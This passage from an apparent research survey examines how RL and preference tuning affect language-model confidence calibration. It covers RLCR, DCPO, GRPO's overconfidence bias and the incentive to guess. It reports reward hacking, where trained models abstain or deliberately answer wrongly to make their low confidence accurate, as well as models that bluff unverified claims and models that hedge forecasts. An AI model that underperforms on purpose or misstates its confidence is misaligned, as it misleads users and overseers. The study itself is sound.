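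### Which results can decide between the explanations

Most of these experiments measured calibration before and after tuning, but few measured anything that could distinguish rescaled confidence from lost information. The table summarizes their main results.

| Work | Type of confidence | AUROC before and after tuning | Recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Token probability | No | No |
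| Kadavath and colleagues | Token probability | No | Tuned model's curves only |
| Slocum and colleagues | Token probability | No | No |
| Leng and colleagues | Stated confidence | Yes | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Token probability | No | Tuned models only |

For token probabilities, rescaling is the better-supported explanation. It is the expected effect of the KL penalty, a single temperature removed most of the error in models from 2022 and 2024, and changing the weight on spread in the objective improved calibration with little effect on accuracy. But all of this evidence concerns calibration, and the scrambled model would pass some of the same tests. The strongest argument against heavy scrambling is indirect. Adjusting the temperature can't make a scrambled model's answers right as often as high confidence levels imply, so it could produce a good calibration curve only by moving nearly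 all the confidence levels toward the average accuracy.

How well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the training. Ordinary PPO left its AUROC about the same on average, while PPO with a biased reward model that scored the confidence numbers brought it close to 0.5, or chance, in several tests. Even in those tests, only the written numbers had clearly lost their information. The same models' token probabilities might have remained informative, but Leng and colleagues' main results don't include the AUROC of those probabilities.

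The Olmo 3 Think checkpoints from before and after DPO would allow a more direct test. An evaluator could give both checkpoints the same proposed answers, read the token probability that each answer is true, and compare AUROC and recalibrated Brier scores. The evaluator could also ask both to state their confidence in those answers, which would show whether DPO had affected stated confidence and token probability differently.

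## Overconfidence after reinforcement learning on correct answers

Preference tuning can make a model overconfident because raters prefer confident responses or a reward model scores them higher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes that influence, since a program checks each answer. But the usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, does not depend on any probability the model states. It also gives guessing a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

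Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. A guess earns an average reward of 0.2, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing would still be the better choice if the chance were 2%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test with right-or-wrong grading. An abstention always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and so has an expected score above 0. They are mainly concerned with benchmarks, because developers choose between models partly by accuracy and so tend to choose models that guess. The same arithmetic applies at every training step in RLVR.

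On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

Kalai and colleagues recommend giving partial credit t for abstaining and stating that credit in the question. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error has the same effect, so 75% credit for abstaining is equivalent to losing 3 points for each error.

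They tested this on SimpleQA by having Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this check lowered every model's score, for example from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. When the prompt offered half credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a 1-point penalty for errors, the check raised every score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30 on the penalty scale. With 75% and 90% credit, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering, even though the prompt stated the credit for abstaining.

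### Confidence under a right-or-wrong reward

In experiments, stated confidence usually ends up close to 100%. The incentive to guess doesn't by itself imply this, because a reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence gives the model no incentive to raise or lower it.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO. During training, the model's average confidence on 2024 AIME problems rose from about 88% to above 98%, and its confidence varied less between answers.

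Their results on five sets of mathematics problems show why ECE is a poor guide here:

| Type of confidence | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 46% → 57% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Token probability | 49% → 60% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.80 → 0.75 |

ECE improved for both the model's stated confidence and its token probabilities, but only because the model got more problems right. AUROC fell for both. After training, stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, while token probabilities still did so fairly well.

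Ma and colleagues argue that this reward inherently causes overconfidence because, without a term that keeps responses varied, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows only that this is one of the best policies, since a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses gets the same reward. A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Near-certainty is justified on training problems that a model has learned to solve every time, but the model may carry that certainty over to new problems that it gets wrong.

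### Adding the Brier score to the reward

If the trouble is that the reward ignores confidence, the obvious remedy is to include it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

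A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

It isn't obvious that this reward is safe, because a model could avoid the Brier penalty by giving answers that it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. Let p be the chance that a given answer is right. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as in the earlier proof that the score is proper, so the expected reward is

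p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

= p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the best confidence to state is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This reward is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The same proof works for other proper scores if their penalties are bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough. It fails for the logarithmic score, which can make a deliberately wrong answer the best choice, as the next section explains.

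RLCR doesn't discourage guessing itself. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence, more than an empty answer with 0% confidence. The average is lower if the model states any other confidence in the guess.

Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one set of models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They trained a second set on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The RLCR models wrote their reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence score. The RLVR models used for comparison gave no confidence score during training, so the researchers prompted them for one afterward.

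In the table, "other" means the average over six different question sets for the models trained on HotpotQA and five for those trained on mathematics.

| Training → test questions | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA → other | Base | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
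| | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics → mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics → other | Base | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The RLVR model trained on HotpotQA has a Brier score and an ECE that both equal its error rate, which is 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere. A model that gave 100% confidence for every answer would get the same values. On CommonsenseQA, where all the models were right about 90% of the time, such high confidence made RLVR look well calibrated.

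RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA is limited evidence of improvement, because stating 62% confidence, the model's accuracy, for every answer would give an ECE of zero. Doing so would also give a Brier score of 0.235, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 required no ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that RLCR made the model's stated confidence informative.

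That information may not have been new. Damani and colleagues also measured the RLVR model's token probabilities for its HotpotQA answers and found an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above that of RLCR's stated confidence. So the RLVR model's token probabilities still distinguished likely errors from likely successes, even though its stated confidence did not. On mathematics, the token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52, probably because the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning and then copies it out.

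A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to judge the RLVR model's solutions, did about as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and better on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78. It transferred less well to other questions, where its AUROC was 0.58 after training on HotpotQA and 0.55 after training on mathematics, compared with 0.68 and 0.60 for RLCR.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the RLVR model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. They also trained a model with half credit for abstaining, similar to what Kalai and colleagues proposed, and its ECE was 0.31. Such a reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

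### How well RLCR holds up elsewhere

The gains on HotpotQA were smaller with other starting models. Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, and the RLCR version had an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the RLVR version. But the RLCR version's AUROC was 0.58, and its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than a constant forecast. Both models did better on the other question sets, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.71.

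Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared RLVR with RLCR independently, training on mathematics problems:

| Starting model | Accuracy, RLVR and RLCR | AUROC, RLVR and RLCR | ECE, RLVR and RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 54.8% | 0.45, 0.58 | 0.40, 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 66.0% | 0.66, 0.76 | 0.32, 0.16 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5%, 52.1% | 0.51, 0.80 | 0.35, 0.29 |

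These figures are for mathematics tests. RLCR improved AUROC and ECE for all three models but lowered the Llama model's accuracy by more than 7 points. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it describes only the best possible policy, not how training approaches it.

In one case the reward had almost no effect on confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an RLCR-style run that trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions for 437 steps. Average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while ECE ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 because accuracy went up and down. The researchers had done little tuning, so the run shows only that calibration doesn't appear automatically.

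A possible reason is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already produces. If a model never writes "40%", training can't reinforce that answer, even when it would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about RLCR, and a later section covers how few confidence values such models use.

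### Separate signals for the answer and the confidence

Ordinary GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response. Under RLCR, a badly chosen confidence lowers the reward for the whole response, which affects how training adjusts the reasoning tokens even when the reasoning is sound. Several later methods therefore score the reasoning and the confidence separately.

Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration when a model is overconfident. Responses with high stated confidence are right more often than others, so training for accuracy makes them more likely. But training for calibration makes them less likely, because the model's confidence is too high on average. The paper's derivation, however, holds accuracy fixed when calculating the effect on calibration. Getting more answers right also makes an overconfident model better calibrated,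 which reduces the conflict.

Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning tokens for correctness and, separately, the confidence tokens for closeness to a target. The target is a weighted average of whether this answer was right and the share of the group's answers that were right. Across the five mathematics problem sets, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When the researchers removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

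Plain GRPO reached 60.4% accuracy when the model gave only an answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. Much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy therefore comes from comparing it with a model that didn't have to state its confidence. RLCR lost more accuracy on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where it scored 26.7% against 32.0% for GRPO, and DCPO recovered most of that loss.

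DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper score, because it uses the absolute distance from the target. Suppose the target gives equal weight to the group's accuracy and the answer's own correctness, 70% of the group's answers are right, and the model can't tell which. The target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The model then gets the highest average reward by stating 85% confidence, because that exactly matches the more common target. A proper score's guarantee therefore can't explain DCPO's good results.

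Pavlenko and colleagues keep the Brier score as the confidence reward, but compare a right answer's score only with those of other right answers in the group, and a wrong answer's only with those of other wrong answers. They do this because right answers from an overconfident model tend to earn better Brier scores than wrong ones, however well the model chose its stated confidence. On MATH500, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way had an ECE of 0.030, against 0.059 with RLCR, and slightly lower accuracy (67.9% against 68.7%). For a 7-billion-parameter base model, the two methods were nearly equal in accuracy and Brier score, which is some evidence against the view that a combined reward must lower accuracy.

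Training confidence entirely separately from answers can also leave the model too little to learn from. Damani and colleagues took their finished RLVR model and trained only its analysis and confidence with the Brier score. Accuracy stayed at 62% and ECE fell to 0.08, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right. But AUROC was just 0.53, which means its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score of 0.24 was about what a constant forecast would get.

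In Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, the model states two confidence scores, one for the soundness of its reasoning and one for its answer. The method adds two penalties to the RLCR reward. One applies to right answers and grows with the gap between the two scores, and the other applies to wrong answers and grows with the confidence in the reasoning. On mathematics, the Llama model reached 56.7% accuracy with RL-ARC, compared with 52.1% with RLCR, and its ECE was 0.25 instead of 0.29. On unfamiliar questions, its ECE was 0.19 instead of 0.28, while its AUROC was 0.64 with both methods.

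Some of this improvement may be a general lowering of confidence. Under the extra penalties, a model gets the most reward on average by stating a confidence below its true chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. This helps when the model is otherwise too confident, but it would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

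### How GRPO can distort a proper reward

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division keeps updates at a similar size for easy and hard questions. Bereket and Leskovec showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) that the division can also make a model overconfident, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

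In one example, an event has a 70% chance of happening. Half of the forecasts in a group are 70%, the other half are 90%, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

| | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90% over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| It does not happen | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.32 |

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the answers in a group forecast 70% while the other half forecast 90%. With a reward based on the Brier score, the 90% forecast scores 0.08 higher than the 70% forecast if the event happens and 0.32 lower if it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.04 lower (0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.04). Subtracting the group's average doesn't affect this difference. But because the group contains two rewards in equal numbers, dividing by the standard deviation then turns them into +1 and −1, however far apart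 they were. The 90% forecast now gets +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training makes it more likely even though it is the worse forecast.

The division removes the size of each error's penalty and leaves only which forecast was closer to the outcome. For any event with a chance above 50%, the higher forecast is closer more often than not, so 99% would also beat 90%.

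With larger and more varied groups the effect is less stark but has the same cause. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of a group's rewards when the event happens, and σ₀ when it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec show that, for large groups, GRPO gives a forecast an average advantage of approximately

p × (its reward above average if the event happens)/σ₁

+ (1 − p) × (its reward above average if it doesn't)/σ₀.

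Without the divisors, this would be the correct advantage. With them, GRPO acts as if the chance of the event were

(p/σ₁) / [p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀].

While the forecasts are still spread evenly from 1% to 99%, σ₀ and σ₁ are equal, so there is no distortion until the forecasts start to converge. If they cluster closely around a value q, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is about q/(1 − q) for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. At 70%, σ₀ is therefore 7/3 times σ₁, and GRPO trains the model toward 84%. Once the forecasts cluster around 84%, the target rises to 93%, and it keeps rising as the forecasts follow it. For events with a chance below 50%, the forecasts move toward zero in the same way.

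Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true probabilities. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and drew each category's true rate of YES at random between 0 and 1. The model was only a table of adjustable probabilities for choosing a forecast from 1% to 99% in each category. The reward was the log of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

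They then trained Qwen3-4B on real experiments in which biologists used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down single genes in human cells. The model had to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. It did in half of the cases, and the test used genes that did not appear in training.

| Test | Training method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
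| Synthetic | GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic | GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| CRISPR | GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CRISPR | GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

PPO and RLOO, which also don't divide by the group's standard deviation, gave almost the same results as the modified GRPO. In the synthetic test, changing the number of updates per batch or the limit on the size of each update made little difference, which leaves the division as the cause.

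In the synthetic test, GRPO moved every category above 50% to 99% and every category below 50% to 1%. This damage didn't affect accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, and no category crossed 50%.

The forecasts also became less informative. A category with a true rate of 55% and one with a rate of 95% both ended up at 99%, so no recalibration map can separate them. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts have a resolution of 0.083, while forecasts of only 1% or 99% have a resolution of 0.063, about a quarter less. The raw Brier score of these two-value forecasts would be about 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

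The loss of discrimination is less certain in the CRISPR test. The test covered about 1,400 questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.014, and a gap of 0.03 could partly be due to chance. The gap in ECE is far too large to be explained by chance. Bereket and Leskovec also evaluated GRPO at the same late checkpoint as the other methods, although its reward on validation questions had begun to fall early in training. A developer who watched that reward would have stopped training sooner and seen less damage.

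Both tests used the logarithmic score. For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec only calculated the advantages, which showed the same bias. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later trained a much larger model to forecast real events and compared GRPO with and without the division. The division made the probability scores worse and left accuracy largely unchanged. They also extended the theory to questions with several possible outcomes, where GRPO in effect divides each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards that outcome would produce. Depending on those spreads, the forecasts can become too extreme, too flat, or tilted toward the wrong outcomes.

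The mechanism requires all the forecasts in a group to be scored against the same outcome, as forecasts of an event in the world always are. When a model rates its own answers, some in the group may be right and others wrong, and dividing all their rewards by the same number doesn't favor either kind. But if every sampled answer to a question is the same, they are all right or all wrong, and the bias toward extreme confidence returns. Damani and colleagues left the division out of their training, so their results don't show what RLCR would do with standard GRPO.

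The RLVR and RLCR models had the same starting point and optimizer, but only the RLVR model, which was trained with a right-or-wrong reward, ended up stating nearly 100% confidence in every answer. Bereket and Leskovec used a proper scoring rule as the reward throughout and produced severe overconfidence by changing one step of the optimizer. Either the reward or the optimizer can therefore cause miscalibration on its own, so a developer who adopts a proper scoring rule still has to check the trained model's probabilities against outcomes.

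## Hedging: avoiding penalties by committing to less

A developer who adds a scoring rule to the reward wants the model to state less confidence when it is likely to be wrong. But a model can avoid penalties by committing to less than its information supports. It may state a probability too close to the base rate, such as 60% for an event that is 70% likely given its evidence. It may decline to answer, or give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state almost no confidence in it. Or it may keep its answer and stated probability but add cautious wording, such as "this is hard to say" or "experts disagree".

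A model that lacks information can give the same cautious answers as one that is hedging. If the only information it has is that 30% of bills of a certain kind pass, then 30% is the right forecast for every such bill. The model is hedging only if it has further information and leaves it out, so cautious answers alone don't prove hedging.

A model's confidence can be clearly too low on easy questions even when it isn't hedging. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mathematics problems from the BigMath dataset. They used the RLCR reward, which subtracts the Brier score from the mark for correctness, and sorted the test problems by how often another model had solved them. On the easy problems, the trained model was right 95% of the time with an average confidence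 of 86%. On the hard ones, it was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of 50%. Across all the problems, its confidence closely matched its accuracy (ECE 0.024), but it did not fully distinguish easy problems from hard ones. An evaluator who looked only at the easy problems would have wrongly concluded that it was hedging.

### The small cost of shading a forecast

Stating q when the true chance is p adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier score, as in the proof that the score is proper. Stating 60% when the true chance is 70% therefore adds only 0.01, and stating 65% adds 0.0025.

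A proper score always penalizes hedging on average, but luck affects the score on any single event far more. The 60% forecast scores 0.07 worse than the 70% forecast if the event happens and 0.13 better if it doesn't. The penalty averages 0.01 per event with a standard deviation of 0.09, so it takes about 340 independent events for the average penalty to reach twice its standard error. For a forecast of 65%, it takes about 1,340.

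Training uses the same noisy outcomes. The average push toward the right number is proportional to the remaining gap, so it weakens as the forecast improves, while the noise stays about the same. With unlimited data and small enough steps, training would close the gap, but a real run stops after a limited number of steps and may leave the last few points of hedging in place.

The penalty can also be outweighed if another part of the reward slightly favors modest forecasts. Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 for every 10 percentage points a forecast is lowered. When this is combined with the Brier score, forecasting 60% for an event with a 70% chance gives the highest expected reward.

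Some proper scores penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives c for a right answer with confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.130 compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. Under the Brier score, both errors add 0.04 to the average penalty. Tan and colleagues' reward is strictly proper, so a model with perfect control over its reports does best by stating 70%. But if the number it writes is equally likely to be 20 points above or 20 points below some central value, the best central value is 60%.

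In practice, this kind of reward mostly removed overconfidence. Tan and colleagues compared eight rewards, including a right-or-wrong reward and the one above. On BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 points with the right-or-wrong reward and by half a point with the one above. Only one of the eight rewards left average confidence below accuracy, by 4 points.

Training can also leave a much larger error in place. In three other runs, average confidence settled near 10% and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. Two of the three used strictly proper rewards. For a model that is right 40% of the time, always stating 10% lowers the expected score by 0.09 per question, nine times as much as stating 60% instead of 70%. The model's written analysis often expressed high confidence, so the researchers suspect that the model was using a scale from 0 to 10. Most of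 the reruns didn't have this problem. The low numbers were probably a mistake about the scale rather than hedging, but the two would look alike in a table of scores.

### Two models that both say 30%

Suppose two models answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions, of which 60 resolve YES, and both write "30%" every time. Like checkpoint B, which always forecast the base rate, both have perfect calibration, zero resolution and an AUROC of 0.5. Each has a Brier score of 0.21.

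The first model has no further information. The second has information that would separate the questions into a half in which 50% of the events happen and a half in which 10% do. If it reported those numbers, it would score 0.17. But the two models' forecasts are identical, so an evaluator can't tell which model is hedging from the forecasts and outcomes alone, and has to get something else from the models.

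The evaluator can pair each event that happened with one that didn't and ask the model which was more likely. The first model can only guess. On 60 separate pairs, guessing would usually give between 37% and 63% correct, while the second model should get about 74% right if it uses its information. The evaluator can also read the token probabilities of the digits. A model that always prints "30%" may still give more probability to higher numbers when the event is more likely.

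Linear probes can test for information that doesn't affect a model's answers at all. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They gave a fixed reward for claiming that it does, even without a valid proof. In some runs, the model learned to make this claim about nearly every puzzle, including those where it was false. Yet a probe fitted before the training could still recover the correct answer from the network's internal state. These models were bluffing rather than hedging, but the result shows that a model can give nearly the same answer every time and still have the information to do better.

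A successful probe is weaker evidence of hedging than successful comparisons. It shows that the network contains the information, but not that the model could have used it in an answer. A probe can also succeed because some topics have higher base rates than others, so the evaluator should compare it with a simple predictor that sees only the text of the question. If all these tests fail, it is more likely that the model lacks the information, though a better test might still find it.

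### When a wrong answer pays better than an attempt

Some rewards let a model score higher by giving up on a question. Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for when a model deliberately answers wrongly, or abstains, so that its low confidence is accurate.

In their framework, a model states an answer and a confidence c. It earns f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

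p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

They define a pair of reward functions as strictly non-hackable if it has three properties. Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward must be highest when c equals p, as with any strictly proper score. And a model that reports its confidence honestly must get a higher expected reward when its chance of being right is higher. A weaker definition allows ties.

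The last property is the one that prevents giving up, and it has a simple test. A model that honestly reports c earns on average

H(c) = c f(c) + (1 − c) g(c).

The slope of H is

f(c) − g(c) + [c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c)].

The part in brackets is the rate at which the expected reward changes as the model alters its report while its chance of being right stays at c. Under a proper score, the honest report maximizes the expected reward, so this part is zero. The slope is therefore f(c) − g(c), and H rises wherever a right answer earns more than a wrong answer with the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls, the gap is smallest at the lowest confidence, so it is enough to check that f exceeds g there.

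Under their theorem, a reward is weakly non-hackable exactly when f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are the same function, that function is never positive, and f is at least as large as g as confidence approaches zero. If the function is always negative, the reward is strictly non-hackable.

The table applies this to five rewards. Under all of them, a wrong answer with confidence near zero scores about 0, so giving up scores higher whenever an honest attempt would average less than 0.

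| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average for an honest attempt | Giving up pays if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | p | never |
| Brier score alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) | below 100% |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² | never |
| RLCR with a doubled Brier penalty | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | p(2p − 1) | below 50% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | below 65% |

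With the doubled penalty, an attempt with a 70% chance of success earns 0.28 on average, one with a 50% chance earns 0, and one with a 30% chance earns −0.12. The model can avoid a negative average by giving up, but it may not learn to do this gradually. For a question with a 40% chance, becoming slightly less accurate lowers the reward, and only giving up completely raises it, from −0.08 to 0. The model therefore has to produce some replies like "Unknown" with 0% confidence before training can reinforce them.

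The logarithmic score fails because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness can offset it. Tan and colleagues fixed this by weighting the logarithmic part by about 0.19 and setting a minimum confidence of 1/202. With these changes, a right answer never scores lower than a wrong one with the same confidence.

### What happened in training

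Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen 2.5 3B with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In one dataset, HotpotQA-Modified, each question came with ten text sources, two of which contained the needed facts. The researchers removed two sources from each question. Easy questions kept both needed sources, medium questions lost one and hard questions lost both. Abstentions counted as wrong answers.

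| Reward | Accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7%, 42.5%, 21.0% | 0.549 | 0.551 | 0.53 | −0.128 |
| Brier score alone | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.0001 | 0.005 | not reported | 0.000 |
| RLCR | 63.2%, 41.8%, 20.3% | 0.204 | 0.064 | 0.75 | 0.213 |
| RLCR with a doubled Brier penalty | 53.0%, 23.2%, 9.6% | 0.119 | 0.041 | 0.89 | 0.168 |
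| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2%, 6.2%, 2.0% | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.97 | 0.054 |
| The same with the reduced weight | 62.7%, 42.0%, 20.9% | 0.226 | 0.104 | 0.71 | 0.192 |

The model trained on the Brier score alone was almost perfectly calibrated, but its answers were almost always wrong. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. RLCR kept accuracy nearly unchanged.

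The doubled penalty scores better than RLCR on all the usual measures of confidence: Brier score, ECE, AUROC and skill score (42% against 16%). AUROC rises because replies of "Unknown" with 0% confidence are easy to separate from right answers. The damage shows up only in accuracy, either alone or in a combined measure such as accuracy minus the Brier score.

In replies from the last training step with the doubled penalty, the model gave up on some questions but not others. On one question, all eight sampled replies named the same company with 60% or 70% confidence. On another, two replies gave "Hog" with 60% or 70% confidence, and the other six gave variants of "Unknown" with 0%. On a third, all eight gave up. The researchers picked these examples by hand.

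The incentive to give up didn't always have this effect. On BigMath, accuracy was 67.4% with the right-or-wrong reward and 67.1% with the doubled penalty. On DeepMath, a harder set of mathematics problems, it fell from 42.4% to almost zero. Before this training, the model got 25% of the BigMath problems and 16% of the DeepMath problems right. Both averages were below the 50% threshold, so being below it doesn't explain the difference. Tan and colleagues don't establish when a model will learn to exploit this incentive.

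They also measured how often two other models abstained on the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified:

| Model | Before training | Right or wrong | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 27% | 6% | 25% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 42% | 0.3% | 3% | 67% |

RLCR left Qwen 3's abstention rate almost unchanged, although its reward never makes abstaining the better choice. A likely reason is that RLCR gives very little reward for guesses that are unlikely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.01 under RLCR, compared with 0.1 under the right-or-wrong reward. Qwen 3's accuracy on these questions was 18.9% with RLCR and 21.3% with the right-or-wrong reward, so some of the abstentions probably replaced guesses that would have been right.

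### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues recommend that tests give partial credit for abstaining. If a training reward gives too much of this credit, the model may stop answering questions it could get right.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied when this happens. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved grade-school mathematics problems and received a reward of r for a correct answer, b for "I don't know" and zero for a wrong answer. If the model's answers are right with probability p, an attempt has an expected reward of pr, so attempting is better than abstaining when pr is greater than b. The model's p was initially 0.701. With r set to 1, abstaining would therefore have the higher expected reward on an average problem if b were above 0.701.

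This average matters because an update that makes the model more likely to abstain on one problem generally also makes it more likely to abstain on similar problems, including some that it can solve. The researchers counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up attempting at most 20% of new problems.

They ran the same kind of test in seven settings, including four with logic puzzles and two in which a model judged whether programs had bugs. In those six, a claim that the checker didn't verify received a reward of b. In all seven settings, no run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse.

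Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 also survived because the model's attempts got better during training. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, since the attempts have to improve before the model stops making them. To test this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's starting success rate, so better attempts were not rewarded more often. On one set of puzzles with pr/b at 0.95, all four models trained with the checker recovered from an early decline, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed.

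This suggests that developers should raise a model's success rate before they offer much credit for abstaining. On harder logic puzzles with pr/b at 0.92, models trained at that ratio from the start gave the honest answer on at most 47% of the relevant puzzles after 160 steps. Models trained first with a larger reward for attempts stayed at 67% or above. The researchers tested this order of training on the puzzles, not on abstention. Rewarding attempts too much also causes errors. At a ratio of 3, both code models reported bugs in about half of the correct programs.

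### Whether settled outcomes make forecasts vaguer

A common worry is that rewarding forecasts after their outcomes are known will teach models to make safe, vague forecasts. If so, the reliability term would improve while resolution stayed low or fell.

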